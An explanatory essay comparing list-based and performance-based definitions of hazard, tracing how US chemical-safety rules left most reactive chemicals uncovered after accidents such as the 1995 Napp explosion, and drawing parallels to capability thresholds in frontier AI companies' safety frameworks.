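# List-based and performance-based definitions of hazard in frontier AI safety frameworks

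## Hazards, coverage and duties in safety rules

A hazard is a source of possible harm, while a risk also takes into account how likely and how severe the harm is. A safety rule can list in advance the hazards it covers, or it can cover any hazard that an assessment shows could do serious damage. Most companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models, use a short list of dangerous capabilities in their published safety frameworks. US regulators also mostly chose lists when they wrote rules for chemical plants in the early 1990s, and the accidents that followed are some evidence of how well lists work.

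One of those accidents happened on 21 April 1995, when a blender exploded at Napp Technologies, a chemical plant in Lodi, New Jersey, and killed five workers. Napp was mixing about 8,100 pounds of sodium hydrosulfite, aluminium powder and potassium carbonate for another company to make an agent for recovering gold from solution. In their *EPA/OSHA Joint Chemical Accident Investigation Report*, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) concluded that a small amount of water, along with heat from a fast-turning mixing bar, had most likely started a self-sustaining reaction.

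OSHA already had a rule against such catastrophes, the Process Safety Management Standard (the PSM Standard). OSHA's *Process Safety Management Rulemaking* recounts that the agency published it in 1992, after a series of disastrous chemical releases around the world. The rule did not clearly apply to Napp's blender because OSHA had relied on a list for reactive chemicals, and had included only substances rated 3 or 4 on a scale of 0 to 4 kept by the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a standards body. Sodium hydrosulfite was rated 2 and aluminium powder 1, and the NFPA had not rated the finished mixture. Napp's customer had rated the mixture 3 on its own safety data sheet, according to *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002), a study by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal body that investigates chemical accidents but cannot make rules.

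### The trigger and the duty

A safety rule has two parts. The coverage trigger is the test for whether the rule applies to a given plant, process or AI model. The duty is what the people in charge must do once the rule applies.

OSHA's PSM Standard has specific criteria for which employers it covers but gives them much more freedom in how they meet their duties. It covers employers that hold more than a threshold quantity of a listed chemical, keep 10,000 pounds or more of flammable liquid or gas in one place, or make explosives or fireworks. These employers must run a safety programme with 14 elements, including a process hazard analysis, which OSHA defines as "an organized and systematic effort" to find and assess the dangers of a process. The method is largely up to the employer, who might use a checklist, a series of "what if" questions or something more formal. The CSB calls the standard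 performance-oriented, which is a fair description of the duty. But for toxic and reactive chemicals, the duty applies only if the employer has a chemical that is on the list.

EPA and OSHA named inadequate hazard analysis as a root cause of the accident at Napp. Four managers had reviewed the job separately, working mainly from safety data sheets. They noted that the ingredients react with water, and all four approved the job. They did not work out every way that water could get into the machine, which had a water-cooled seal and a jacket filled with water and glycol. In July 1996 OSHA issued a bulletin recommending a process safety analysis for all materials with catastrophic potential, including those outside the PSM Standard, for which it was not mandatory.

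Coverage would have legally required a hazard analysis, but it would not have guaranteed a good one. The PSM Standard does not tell employers to look at reactive hazards in particular, and a covered firm could have done the analysis and still overlooked the seal.

The PSM Standard's list of 137 chemicals is a list-based definition of hazard, which names the hazards in advance. A performance-based definition covers anything that an assessment shows could cause a stated kind of harm, whether or not anyone has named it beforehand. The CSB sketched one as an alternative for reactive chemicals, in which the rule would cover a process if experts studied it and found that it could end in catastrophe. Somebody has to be obliged to do that study before anyone knows whether the rule applies, and the CSB suggested using facts such as a firm's industry code, accident history or number of employees to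 decide who. In practice, rules often mix the two approaches. OSHA, for example, covers flammable liquids and gases as a class with a shared property and does not name each one.

Scholars of regulation use some of the same terms differently, mostly to describe duties. They call a rule "prescriptive" if it specifies the means, such as the thickness of a tank wall, and "performance-based" if it sets a result and leaves the means open. A "management-based" rule requires a firm to study its own operations and draw up a plan. The PSM Standard is largely management-based, but that label doesn't indicate which plants the standard covers. A rule can combine a prescriptive duty with a performance-based trigger, or the reverse. From here on, "list-based" and "performance-based" refer to triggers.

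### The case for lists

A list lets firms find out in advance whether a rule applies to them. A plant manager can quickly check the list against the stockroom, and a firm that is fined cannot claim that it had no way of knowing.

Lists are also easy to enforce. An inspector can show that a plant is covered by checking its inventory against the list. Enforcement is harder when OSHA has no specific standard and must rely on its general duty clause, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of serious recognised hazards. OSHA must then show that the hazard exists, that the employer or its industry recognises it, that it is likely to cause death or serious injury, and that there is a feasible way to remove or reduce it. For reactive hazards, the CSB reported that there was no industry consensus standard to help OSHA make this case. The EPA also has a general duty clause, but by 2002 it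 had used its power to issue orders under that clause for a reactive hazard only once.

A short list of the most dangerous chemicals also directs inspectors and engineers to where an accident would do the most damage. The Chemical Abstracts Service, a registry, keeps data on more than 200,000 chemicals that appear on national and international regulatory lists, and no agency can watch all of them closely. Industry made a similar argument in 1996, after six labour unions had petitioned OSHA to widen the PSM Standard. The Chemical Manufacturers Association and the American Petroleum Institute replied that the changes would greatly raise compliance costs for little benefit, and that small businesses would bear much of the cost. Both groups represented firms that would have paid for the changes, but their concern about small businesses is reasonable. The CSB, which wanted wider coverage, accepted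 that a performance-based trigger requires expertise in both the company that does the analysis and the agency that checks it.

I would add — no source is needed for the logic — that a list takes the decision away from the firm.

When coverage depends on a firm's own assessment, the firm can conclude that it has no serious hazard. Napp's managers knew that their ingredients reacted with water and approved the job anyway, so a rule that relied only on their judgement might have failed to cover the blender, just as the list did.

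### What makes a chemical reactive

A list works best when the danger is a property of the listed item itself. Chlorine, for example, is poisonous in any plant that holds it. A list works less well for reactivity, which the CSB describes as "not necessarily an intrinsic property of a single chemical substance".

The best-known kind is the runaway reaction. Many industrial reactions give off heat, and most reactions go faster as they get hotter. The temperature holds steady as long as the cooling system removes heat as fast as the reaction produces it. If cooling falls behind, the mixture warms, the reaction speeds up and produces still more heat, and the vessel may burst or catch fire. Larger quantities are harder to cool because heat arises throughout the mixture but escapes only through its surface, so a reaction that is stable in a flask can run away in a tank.

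Other accidents happen when incompatible substances, which may each be harmless when stored separately, react violently on contact. Some materials decompose when struck or heated, even without contact with another substance. In all these cases, temperature, pressure and concentration affect how severe the accident is, and a trace impurity can catalyze a reaction that would otherwise be slow.

Napp's blender had several of these conditions at once. Water made the sodium hydrosulfite decompose, which released heat, sulphur dioxide and more water. The NFPA rated potassium carbonate 0 for reactivity, but it is alkaline, and alkaline substances dissolve the oxide layer that normally protects aluminium. The safety data sheet for the mixture described a package of up to one 55-gallon drum, while the blender held enough to fill 22. Napp had blended virtually the same recipe in the same machine without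 incident in July 1992, so a rating of the ingredients could hardly have distinguished that batch from the fatal one three years later.

### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer says how it identifies, assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. METR, a research group that evaluates such models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Around the same time, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* named six companies that had made the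 Seoul commitments but not yet published a framework, including Mistral and Zhipu AI.

Companies often revise their safety frameworks. By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller versions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, up to version 3.4. In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). The frameworks are also no longer purely voluntary, since California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one and comply with it.

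Most frameworks start from a few fields of dangerous capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls these Tracked Categories, a term used here for every developer, and has three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The developer sets one or more capability thresholds within each field, which are levels of ability at which it must strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI sets two, High and Critical. A model reaches the High threshold for biology and chemistry if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives novices meaningful help in making known biological or chemical threats. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or can carry out the whole engineering or synthesis cycle through connected equipment with no human involved. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before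 it deploys a model that reaches High, and also during development if the model reaches Critical.

Crossing even the highest threshold changes a developer's duties but does not by itself keep a model off the market. OpenAI's release of Astra is an example. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused work on the model. Constantin reported that from that day OpenAI also monitored all use of Astra with tools, under a system that checks every token (the small units of text a model processes) and adds roughly 20 percent to computing costs. After more tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the threshold because, given suitable tools and access, it could discover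 unknown security holes and work out attacks on a wide range of well-defended systems without a human directing each step. Two days later, on 3 September, OpenAI released Astra with stronger protections, described in its *Safety overview* (2026).

A tracked category corresponds closely to a listed chemical in the PSM Standard, and a capability threshold to a threshold quantity. But anyone can weigh a chemical, whereas a developer has to test for a capability and may underestimate it. A category such as cybersecurity is also far broader than a single chemical, and can include methods of attack that nobody had thought of when the framework was written. The trigger within a category is therefore partly performance-based, because whether a model reaches the threshold depends on an assessment of what it could do. The list determines which assessments the developer has promised to make.

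The duties that follow from these triggers are often vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve companies' documents, found commitments so loose that outsiders would struggle to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had met its commitments. A company that adopted every leading practice its peers already use would score 54 percent, three times the median. Broadening a trigger would do little good if the duties that followed were this vague.

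Even a firm duty applies only to the hazards a framework covers. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it would handle persuasion outside the framework, through rules on how its models behave and how customers may use them, and by investigating misuse. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework covers harmful manipulation. The same persuasive ability in a model could therefore require safeguards under Google DeepMind's framework but not under OpenAI's.

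## How US regulators listed dangerous chemicals and left most reactive ones out

The PSM Standard grew out of a reactive accident in Bhopal, India, where an uncontrolled reaction at a plant in December 1984 released about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate and killed more than 2,000 people. OSHA then inspected American producers and users of the chemical. According to *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), the notice that enacted the standard, OSHA found that its own rules dealt mainly with routine exposure and did little to prevent large, sudden releases. After a release at a plant in Institute, West Virginia, injured 135 people in August 1985, OSHA began a programme of special inspections in part of the chemical industry.

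The final report on those inspections argued against rules that specify equipment and methods because they "tend to freeze technology". OSHA followed that advice when it drafted employers' duties under the PSM Standard, but not when it decided which chemicals the standard would cover. Employers still find out whether a toxic or reactive chemical is covered by checking the list that OSHA published in 1992.

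### OSHA's list

OSHA proposed the standard on 17 July 1990. Four months later Congress passed the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, which required OSHA to issue such a standard and to draw up a list of highly hazardous chemicals. The list had to include "toxic, flammable, highly reactive, and explosive substances", and OSHA had to decide which substances were highly reactive.

OSHA chose its chemicals by consulting lists that other bodies had already drawn up. In *Process Safety Management and Prevention of Major Chemical Accidents* (2013), it named ten sources, including New Jersey's and Delaware's laws on chemical accidents, a European directive, a World Bank manual and a US Department of Transportation guide for emergency crews. Every chemical OSHA chose appeared in at least one of these sources as needing a high degree of control, and most appeared in several.

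Checking existing lists is a sensible way to find chemicals that are well known to be dangerous. If regulators in New Jersey and Brussels have both listed a gas, it is probably dangerous. But agreement among lists is weaker evidence than it seems, because the people who compile one list often consult the others. And a hazard that none of the compilers had considered could not get onto OSHA's list, however many sources the agency checked.

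For reactive chemicals, OSHA relied on a single source, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB). This was the National Fire Protection Association's NFPA 49, *Hazardous Chemicals Data*, which rated 325 chemicals. OSHA used the 1975 edition, which was 17 years old when the standard came out, and listed the chemicals with the two highest reactivity ratings. A substance rated 4 can readily detonate, or decompose or react explosively, at normal temperatures and pressures. A substance rated 3 can do the same, but only if a strong trigger sets it off or it is heated in a confined space.

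OSHA's finished list has 137 entries. Six are second names for chemicals listed elsewhere, so it covers 131 distinct substances. Of these, 38 are highly reactive, 13 with a rating of 4 and 25 with a rating of 3. OSHA has since acknowledged that the list "does not cover all highly reactive chemicals".

The standard covers some reactive processes because they involve a flammable chemical. The employer must then address all the chemical hazards of the process, including reactive ones. The CSB gives the example of 1,3-butadiene, a flammable gas whose molecules can give off heat as they link together into polymers. A plant that makes these polymers is covered if it holds enough butadiene, but a plant that blends solid powders, as Napp did, may not be.

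The list also became outdated quickly. The NFPA changed some of its chemicals and ratings in 1991, before OSHA had issued the final rule, and again in 1994. OSHA adopted neither set of changes. The NFPA discontinued NFPA 49 in 1998, and OSHA's selection is still based on an old edition of it.

### A rating for firefighters

The purpose of NFPA 49 was a bigger problem than its age. Its ratings belong to the NFPA 704 system, best known for the coloured diamonds on tanks and warehouse doors. The association developed that system to help emergency crews. Firefighters at a burning warehouse need to know whether the drums inside might explode and whether it is safe to spray them with water. They have no time to study the plant's chemistry, and a number from 0 to 4 gives them a useful warning.

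The number describes how unstable a pure substance or product is under normal storage conditions. It doesn't account for contact with other substances, except water. It also leaves out process conditions, although chemical plants routinely heat, pressurize and mix substances.

The ratings also depended heavily on judgement. The NFPA introduced some measured criteria in 1990 and 1996, but the system remained mostly qualitative, and the CSB found that ratings for the same chemical could vary considerably between companies. NFPA 49 had only 325 entries, a tiny share of the chemicals in industrial use, and OSHA could not tell from a missing entry whether a chemical was safe.

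The NFPA told the CSB in correspondence that its ratings, which OSHA had used, were not enough on their own to decide which reactive chemicals a regulator should list, because they considered only one aspect of reactivity. Its staff repeated this at a public hearing in May 2002. The association had renamed the scale from "reactivity" to "instability" in 1996 to make its meaning clearer. When OSHA drew up its list, the scale was still called a reactivity rating and Congress had asked for "highly reactive" substances, which may help to explain why OSHA used it.

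OSHA's cut-off excluded some reactive chemicals, and its reliance on NFPA ratings excluded others. If OSHA had included substances rated 2, it would have listed sodium hydrosulfite, the main hazard in Napp's blender, and the standard would have applied if Napp held more than the threshold quantity. A lower cut-off would still have missed chemicals that the NFPA had never rated, and those it had rated 0 because they are stable until they come into contact with something else. The CSB calculated that even if OSHA added every chemical rated 1 to 4, the list would include fewer than half of the chemicals involved in the reactive accidents the CSB had studied.

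### EPA's list

EPA had a similar task under the same Act, and its list included no reactive chemicals. Congress told it to list at least 100 substances whose accidental release could kill or injure people or seriously harm their health or the environment. Congress required EPA to consider reactivity when choosing them, along with toxicity, flammability and other properties.

EPA published its list in January 1994. In 1996 it added accident prevention rules, basing the requirements for more hazardous processes on OSHA's PSM Standard (*RMP Rulemaking Redux*, by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond). The list and the rules together make up the Risk Management Program rule (the RMP rule), which protects the public outside the plant, while the PSM Standard protects workers inside it. EPA chose the 130 chemicals on the original list for toxicity or flammability, for which it had well-defined criteria,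 and chose none for reactivity.

EPA had looked for a property of individual chemicals that would show how reactive they were, but could not find one because so much depended on the site and the process. When the CSB asked about this in 2001, EPA replied that there had been "insufficient technical information for developing criteria for identifying reactive substances" and that it still had not found a technically sound method.

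That answer was fair but incomplete. EPA understood that reactivity is often not a property of a single substance, so it declined to use a rating that would have suggested otherwise. But the result was worse for people living near chemical plants, because EPA covered a reactive chemical only if it was also toxic or flammable enough to be listed. OSHA's measure, though flawed, covered 38 of the most unstable chemicals.

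The wording of the law was another obstacle. The section that gives EPA its authority explicitly calls for a "List of Substances", and EPA has listed only named chemicals. Congress had also told OSHA to draw up a list, and OSHA still covered flammable materials as a class, which suggests that such wording doesn't rule out a broader approach. But the two agencies work under different sections of the Act, and a company could have challenged EPA in court if EPA had used a power to list substances to regulate mixtures or conditions. In 2002 the CSB advised EPA to ask Congress for more authority if it needed it.

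### The unions' petition and the industry's reply

After the explosion at Napp in 1995, six labour unions petitioned OSHA for an emergency revision of the PSM Standard. The unions included the United Steelworkers, the Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers and the firefighters' union. In a follow-up letter, they asked OSHA to consider adding the chemicals that the NFPA rated 1 and 2. They also wanted it to examine whether the ratings were adequate, consider the conditions in which firms use chemicals, align its list with EPA's, and give workers and unions a larger role.

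In their February 1996 reply, the Chemical Manufacturers Association and the American Petroleum Institute opposed any revision. Besides their objections about cost and small businesses, they had looked at several other ways to regulate reactive chemicals and concluded that each had technical difficulties, a significant cost and minimal benefit.

The associations had a good case against adding all the chemicals rated 1 and 2. A rating of 1 means a substance is normally stable and becomes unstable only at high temperatures and pressures. A firm that held enough of such a substance would have had to run the full 14-element safety programme, even if it stored the substance safely in sealed drums. Meanwhile, a firm that mixed two unrated chemicals in a hot reactor might still have been exempt. The CSB later found that the change would reach fewer than half of the chemicals involved in accidents,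 which supports the associations' doubts about its benefit.

But this was an argument against a longer list, and the unions had also raised questions about the rating system and conditions of use. Those questions concerned the reason the list had failed at Napp. A rule that applied only to dangerous uses of a chemical could have exempted many of the small firms the associations were worried about. EPA's rule and the European Union's Seveso II directive, which governs major accident hazards, already excused firms from some duties if they could document that a reasonable worst case would not be catastrophic.

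A hazard analysis is expensive for a small firm with few engineers, but such a firm is also less likely to know about a dangerous reaction without one. In 2001 a trade association for makers of speciality chemicals, many of them small or medium-sized, asked its members how they managed reactive hazards. Only two of the ten that answered used test data to identify them. Ten replies from about 300 members are too few to say much about the industry, but they give no reason to think that small firms were managing these hazards well.

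It is harder to judge whether the benefit would have been minimal. The CSB later found an average of about five deaths a year from reactive accidents, using data it considered incomplete. That is few compared with the thousands of Americans who die at work every year, and if a broader rule had cost billions of dollars, the associations might have been right on a simple count of lives saved. But the standard exists to prevent rare disasters, and an average over two decades without a disaster on the scale of Bhopal is weak evidence of how likely one is.

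In comments on a later EPA proposal, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022) and other business groups said that "reportable accidents and major incidents stand at record lows". If that is right, it is good evidence that companies have become better at managing the hazards the rules cover. It is weaker evidence about reactive chemicals, because the accident histories that firms send to EPA concern processes with listed substances. Only a quarter of the reactive accidents that the CSB identified for June 1994 to June 1999 appeared in those histories. Leaving a hazard off a list can therefore also keep accidents involving it out of the data that regulators would use to notice the omission.

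### The number of possible combinations

The technical objection is stronger. If the danger comes from combinations of chemicals, a regulator who wants to list every hazard has to consider every combination, and the number of combinations grows very fast as chemicals are added. A set of *n* chemicals has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the 200,000 or more chemicals on the world's regulatory lists make about 20 billion pairs. A laboratory that tested one pair a minute, nonstop, would need about 38,000 years to test them all.

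Even that would leave out most of the problem. The same chemicals form more than a quadrillion groups of three, and each pair or group may behave differently at different temperatures and concentrations, so no agency could write a complete list of dangerous mixtures. Most combinations are harmless, and most will never occur in any plant, but nobody can tell which to leave out without knowing something about the chemicals and how people use them.

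For a single plant, the same calculation gives a manageable number of pairs. A site with 50 chemicals has 1,225. The three ingredients in Napp's blender, together with the water and glycol in its jacket, make ten. Engineers often check these pairs with an interaction matrix, a chart that lists a site's chemicals along both sides and shows which pairs react dangerously. Seven of the nine companies that answered a CSB survey already used one.

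Most of the companies considered only two chemicals at a time, so they could miss a reaction that needed three. A chart of pairs also does not by itself show what happens at a higher temperature, and someone has to think of including water when it is not an ingredient. But engineers rarely have to discover the chemistry themselves, since more than 90 percent of the accidents the CSB studied involved reactive hazards already documented in publicly available literature.

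EPA and the industry associations were right that nobody had a simple test for reactivity that would work for every chemical everywhere, but it does not follow that regulators should have left the rules as they were. Regulators can require each firm to examine the mixtures its own process could produce without first determining which of 20 billion pairs are dangerous. The number of combinations is therefore a strong argument against a national list of mixtures, but a much weaker one against this kind of requirement.

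To avoid covering swimming pools and hairdressers, such a rule would still need a cruder test to decide which firms must do the study, and that test would also have gaps.

### Three decades without a new rule

OSHA did not make the emergency revision that the unions had asked for. In October 1997, OSHA and EPA investigators recommended in their joint report on Napp that both agencies review their lists and consider adding reactive substances, but neither agency changed its list. In 2000, OSHA put reactive chemicals on its regulatory agenda, the government's published schedule of planned rules. It planned to issue an advance notice, which asks for public comment before an agency drafts a rule. In May 2001, OSHA said it would take the matter up that year, but in December it dropped the item, and it never published the notice.

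By then the CSB was investigating. In May 2002 John Henshaw, the head of OSHA, wrote to the board that his agency would reconsider the issue and might return it to a future agenda. Nine days later the board held a public hearing in Paterson, New Jersey, where a runaway reaction at a dye plant had injured nine workers in 1998. OSHA and EPA had declined an invitation to take part.

That autumn, the CSB recommended that OSHA use objective criteria to extend the PSM Standard to hazards that arise from combinations of chemicals and from process conditions. It suggested, for example, classifying reactions by the heat or toxic gas they give off. It also asked OSHA to require covered employers to consult several sources of information about their chemicals and to evaluate reactive hazards explicitly. The CSB made a similar recommendation to EPA for the RMP rule.

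The unions filed their petition again in 2003. That November, OSHA rejected a separate, much more modest recommendation from the Chemical Safety Board to record reactive accidents in a way that would show whether they were becoming less common. OSHA began to collect such information in 2014, and the board closed the recommendation as satisfied in October 2021, according to the board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary*. OSHA told the board that it wanted the data partly to support a new rule.

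The next serious attempt at reform came after ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, on 17 April 2013, killing at least 15 people, most of them firefighters. The PSM Standard did not cover the depot. That August President Obama ordered a review of chemical safety, including whether OSHA and EPA should expand their lists, according to OSHA's *Process Safety Management (PSM); Stakeholder Meeting* (2022).

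In December 2013 OSHA asked the public for information on 17 possible changes to its rules and their enforcement, including wider coverage of reactive hazards and an update to the chemical list. OSHA wrote that it had "long been aware of the need" to deal with reactive chemicals. It also asked for ways to keep the list up to date as scientists discovered new hazards, and for comments on New Jersey's approach, which covers some reactive mixtures. EPA made its own request for information in *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2014).

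OSHA then had to consult small businesses before it could propose a rule, and it finished doing so in 2016. Afterwards it moved the project to its list of long-term actions, where agencies put rules they do not expect to work on soon. It later brought the project back and held a public meeting in October 2022. An explosion in December 2020 at a plant in Belle, West Virginia, where the company Optima Belle was drying a chemical, also led the CSB to repeat its 2002 recommendations to both agencies.

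OSHA still did not publish a proposal. In its autumn 2024 agenda, it moved the project back from the "proposed rule" stage to "pre-rule", and in 2025 it returned the project to the long-term list, as Safety+Health reported in *Trump administration publishes its latest regulatory agenda*.

Party politics cannot explain all of this. The Clinton administration received the first petition and did not act on it for years, the Bush administration dropped the project, the Obama administration revived it without proposing a rule, and it suffered another setback in the last months of the Biden administration. OSHA had completed the original standard much faster, going from proposal to final rule in 19 months despite more than 175 written comments and almost 4,000 pages of testimony.

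Congress ordered OSHA to issue the original standard soon after several fatal explosions, including one at a Phillips plant in 1989 that killed 24 people by OSHA's count. No law has required OSHA to do the same for reactive mixtures. Accidents with these mixtures have also mostly killed a few people at a time, in different industries and with different chemicals, which makes them harder to see as one problem.

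### The position in late 2026

OSHA's list has the same 137 entries it had in 1992. Safety+Health's *Trump administration issues latest regulatory agenda* (2026) reports that the government published its most recent regulatory agenda on 3 July 2026, with 30 items from OSHA. The trade magazine ISHN described changes to the PSM Standard as "distant prospects" on the long-term part of the agenda. OSHA has not formally abandoned the project, but it has yet to propose any text more than 31 years after the explosion at Napp.

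EPA is revising its rule, mostly to reduce what it requires. In 2024 it added new duties for covered plants. In February 2026 it proposed to remove or change several of them and bring the RMP rule closer to OSHA's PSM Standard, which it estimated would save companies about $235 million a year or more. It planned to issue a final rule in late 2026. The proposal concerns the toxic and flammable substances already on EPA's list, and EPA states that it would not address accidental releases of any others. Moving closer to OSHA's standard would not help with reactive chemicals, because EPA would match only the duties and keep its own list.

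The CSB may not be able to press either agency for much longer. The Trump administration has asked Congress to eliminate the board, the only independent federal body that investigates major chemical accidents (Ludwig, 2026, *Trump Moved to Eliminate Chemical Safety Board Before Deadly Spill Killed 11*). The board was still operating on 12 November 2026, when it released a safety video about equipment that lets workers shut off a flow of chemicals remotely. It had asked OSHA and EPA in 2024 for stronger rules on such equipment, and *Chemical Safety Board Renews Warning on Industrial Fire Safeguards* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reported that both recommendations were still open. The board can keep repeating its advice on reactive chemicals as long as Congress funds it, but only OSHA, EPA or Congress can change which plants the rules cover.

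## The accidents that fell outside the chemical lists

When the unions and the industry associations argued over the PSM Standard in the 1990s, neither side had a reliable count of accidents involving reactive chemicals. OSHA's inspection records included about 70 percent of the accidents that the CSB later identified, but OSHA had not marked any of them as reactive. The CSB had to make its own count for its 2002 study.

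The search covered more than 40 sources, including government databases, technical journals and news reports. It included sudden events in which an uncontrolled reaction sharply raised the temperature or pressure, or gave off gas, but only if they had serious consequences, such as an injury, major property damage or an evacuation of the neighbourhood. It excluded events in transport, laboratories, mines, military sites and explosives factories, along with ordinary fires in which a fuel burns in air.

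The CSB found 167 such accidents in the United States between January 1980 and June 2001. Forty-eight of them killed a total of 108 people. Twelve accidents accounted for 67 of those deaths, including 17 in an explosion at an ARCO Chemical plant in Channelview, Texas, in July 1990. Nearly 50 of the 167 accidents affected people outside the plant.

The CSB called its tally "almost certainly an underestimate" in *Incident Data* (2003), which made the raw data public. It believed it had found most of the accidents that attracted wide attention but had probably missed many smaller ones and near misses. It also could not check everything in its sources, some of which were incomplete or wrong. For these reasons, the CSB did not use the data to estimate how often reactive accidents happen or whether they are becoming more common. The percentages that follow describe only the accidents it found,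 and smaller accidents may involve a different mix of chemicals.

### What went wrong in the 167 accidents

The CSB found that only a quarter of the reactive accidents had happened in reactors, the vessels in which plants carry out reactions on purpose. Almost as many involved storage equipment such as tanks and rail cars, and another 22 percent involved other process equipment, such as mixers and dryers. Many people in the industry had assumed that most reactive accidents were runaway reactions inside reactors. About 30 percent of the accidents took place outside chemical manufacturing, in businesses that stored or used chemicals in bulk.

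Contact between incompatible chemicals caused 36 percent of the accidents, and runaway reactions caused 35 percent. Another 10 percent involved materials sensitive to heat or impact, and the CSB could not determine the hazard in the remaining 19 percent.

An accident at the Whitehall Leather Company in Michigan shows how simple a dangerous reaction between incompatible chemicals can be. One night in June 1999, a truck driver arrived with a load of sodium hydrosulfide solution. The shift supervisor had only ever received one product at night, ferrous sulfate, which the staff called "pickle acid". He assumed this was more of it and sent the driver to the pickle acid tank. The two chemicals produced hydrogen sulfide, a poisonous gas, which killed the driver. OSHA had listed neither chemical, and the NFPA had rated neither.

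The accidents also involved more than 40 classes of chemical. Acids were the most common, but they were involved in only 38 of the 167 accidents, and water was involved in 14. A regulator could not have covered most of the accidents by singling out one or two dangerous classes.

### How many accidents the rules would have reached

The CSB checked whether the two federal rules covered the chemicals in each accident. It counted a chemical as covered by the PSM Standard if OSHA had listed it or if it met OSHA's definition of a flammable substance, and as covered by the RMP rule if it was on EPA's list.

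| Rule | Chemicals covered | Chemicals not covered | Could not be determined |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSM Standard (OSHA) | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| RMP rule (EPA) | 20% | 60% | 20% |

Between 50 and 70 percent of the accidents involved chemicals not covered by the PSM Standard, and 60 to 80 percent involved chemicals not covered by the RMP rule, depending on how the undetermined cases are counted. Even the lower figures are high for rules that Congress ordered partly with reactive chemicals in mind.

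These percentages show what share of the accidents would involve a covered chemical if they happened under the present rules. They do not measure how well the rules worked where they applied, because the CSB included all 167 accidents, even those that happened before OSHA issued its standard in 1992. Six of the twelve deadliest, including the explosion at Channelview, happened before then. The owners of those plants had no PSM Standard to follow, so an accident with a "covered" chemical is often no evidence that the standard failed. The comparison is still useful because neither agency has added reactive chemicals to its list.

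The figures also cannot show whether covered plants are safer. If half of the country's reactive chemistry used chemicals outside the standard, half of the accidents would fall outside it even if the standard had never prevented one. Measuring prevention would require comparing accident rates at covered and uncovered plants, and the CSB did not have the data for that.

The CSB classified chemicals rather than processes, and it often did not know how much of a chemical a plant had or how concentrated it was. It may therefore have counted some accidents as covered when the plant held less than the threshold quantity, and others as uncovered when another chemical in the same process would have brought the plant under the standard. These errors would partly cancel out, but nobody knows which is larger.

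OSHA's list of highly reactive chemicals seems to have accounted for only a small part of the coverage. Chemicals with the NFPA's two highest ratings, from which OSHA drew that list, featured in about 11 percent of the accidents, while OSHA's standard covered the chemicals in 30 percent. Most of the difference probably comes from chemicals that OSHA covered because they were flammable or toxic. EPA's 20 percent must come entirely from such chemicals, because EPA listed none for reactivity. So when the rules did cover a reactive accident, it was mostly because the chemical happened to be dangerous in some other way as well.

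### Testing a longer list

The CSB's data can show how many of the accidents the longer list suggested by the unions would have covered. The CSB sorted the accidents by the NFPA rating of the chemicals involved, and the last column of the table gives the cumulative share, starting from the top row.

| NFPA rating | Share of accidents | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (least stable) | 3% | 3% |
| 3 | 8% | 11% |
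| 2 | 20% | 31% |
| 1 | 11% | 42% |
| 0 (normally stable) | 21% | 63% |
| Not rated | 36% | 99% |

If OSHA had listed every chemical that the NFPA rated from 1 to 4, its list would have included the chemicals in 42 percent of the accidents (3 + 8 + 20 + 11). The other 57 percent involved chemicals that the NFPA had rated 0 or had not rated. The shares add up to 99 percent because of rounding.

I think it is a little unfair to treat this as a defeat for the longer list, as accounts usually do. Raising the share from 11 to 42 percent would have been a large improvement. Most of it would have come from the chemicals rated 2, which can change violently at high temperatures and pressures. Adding only those would have raised the share to 31 percent and covered the main hazard at Napp, without the burden of regulating every chemical rated 1. The real gain would have been smaller, because the standard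 already covered some of these chemicals as flammable, but it is hard to call minimal.

The longer list is still not a complete solution, however, and more ratings would not have made it one. In 36 percent of the accidents, the chemicals had no NFPA rating, though the NFPA could in principle have rated them. But in another 21 percent, the NFPA had already rated the chemicals as stable even in a fire, and those accidents happened because of something the rating does not measure.

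### Morton International, 1998

On 8 April 1998, a runaway reaction blew the hatch off a 2,000-gallon kettle at a Morton International plant in Paterson, New Jersey. Nine workers were hurt, two of them badly burned. The accident led the CSB to study reactive hazards across the whole industry.

Morton was making a yellow dye for tinting fuel by heating a mixture of two chemicals, ortho-nitrochlorobenzene and 2-ethylhexylamine. According to the CSB's *Chemical Manufacturing Incident*, neither gives off heat by itself at the temperatures Morton used. Together they start to react at 38°C, and the reaction becomes rapid at around 75°C. At 195°C the dye starts to break down, releasing more heat and a lot of gas. Morton's instructions called for a final temperature of 150 to 153°C, only about 40 degrees lower.

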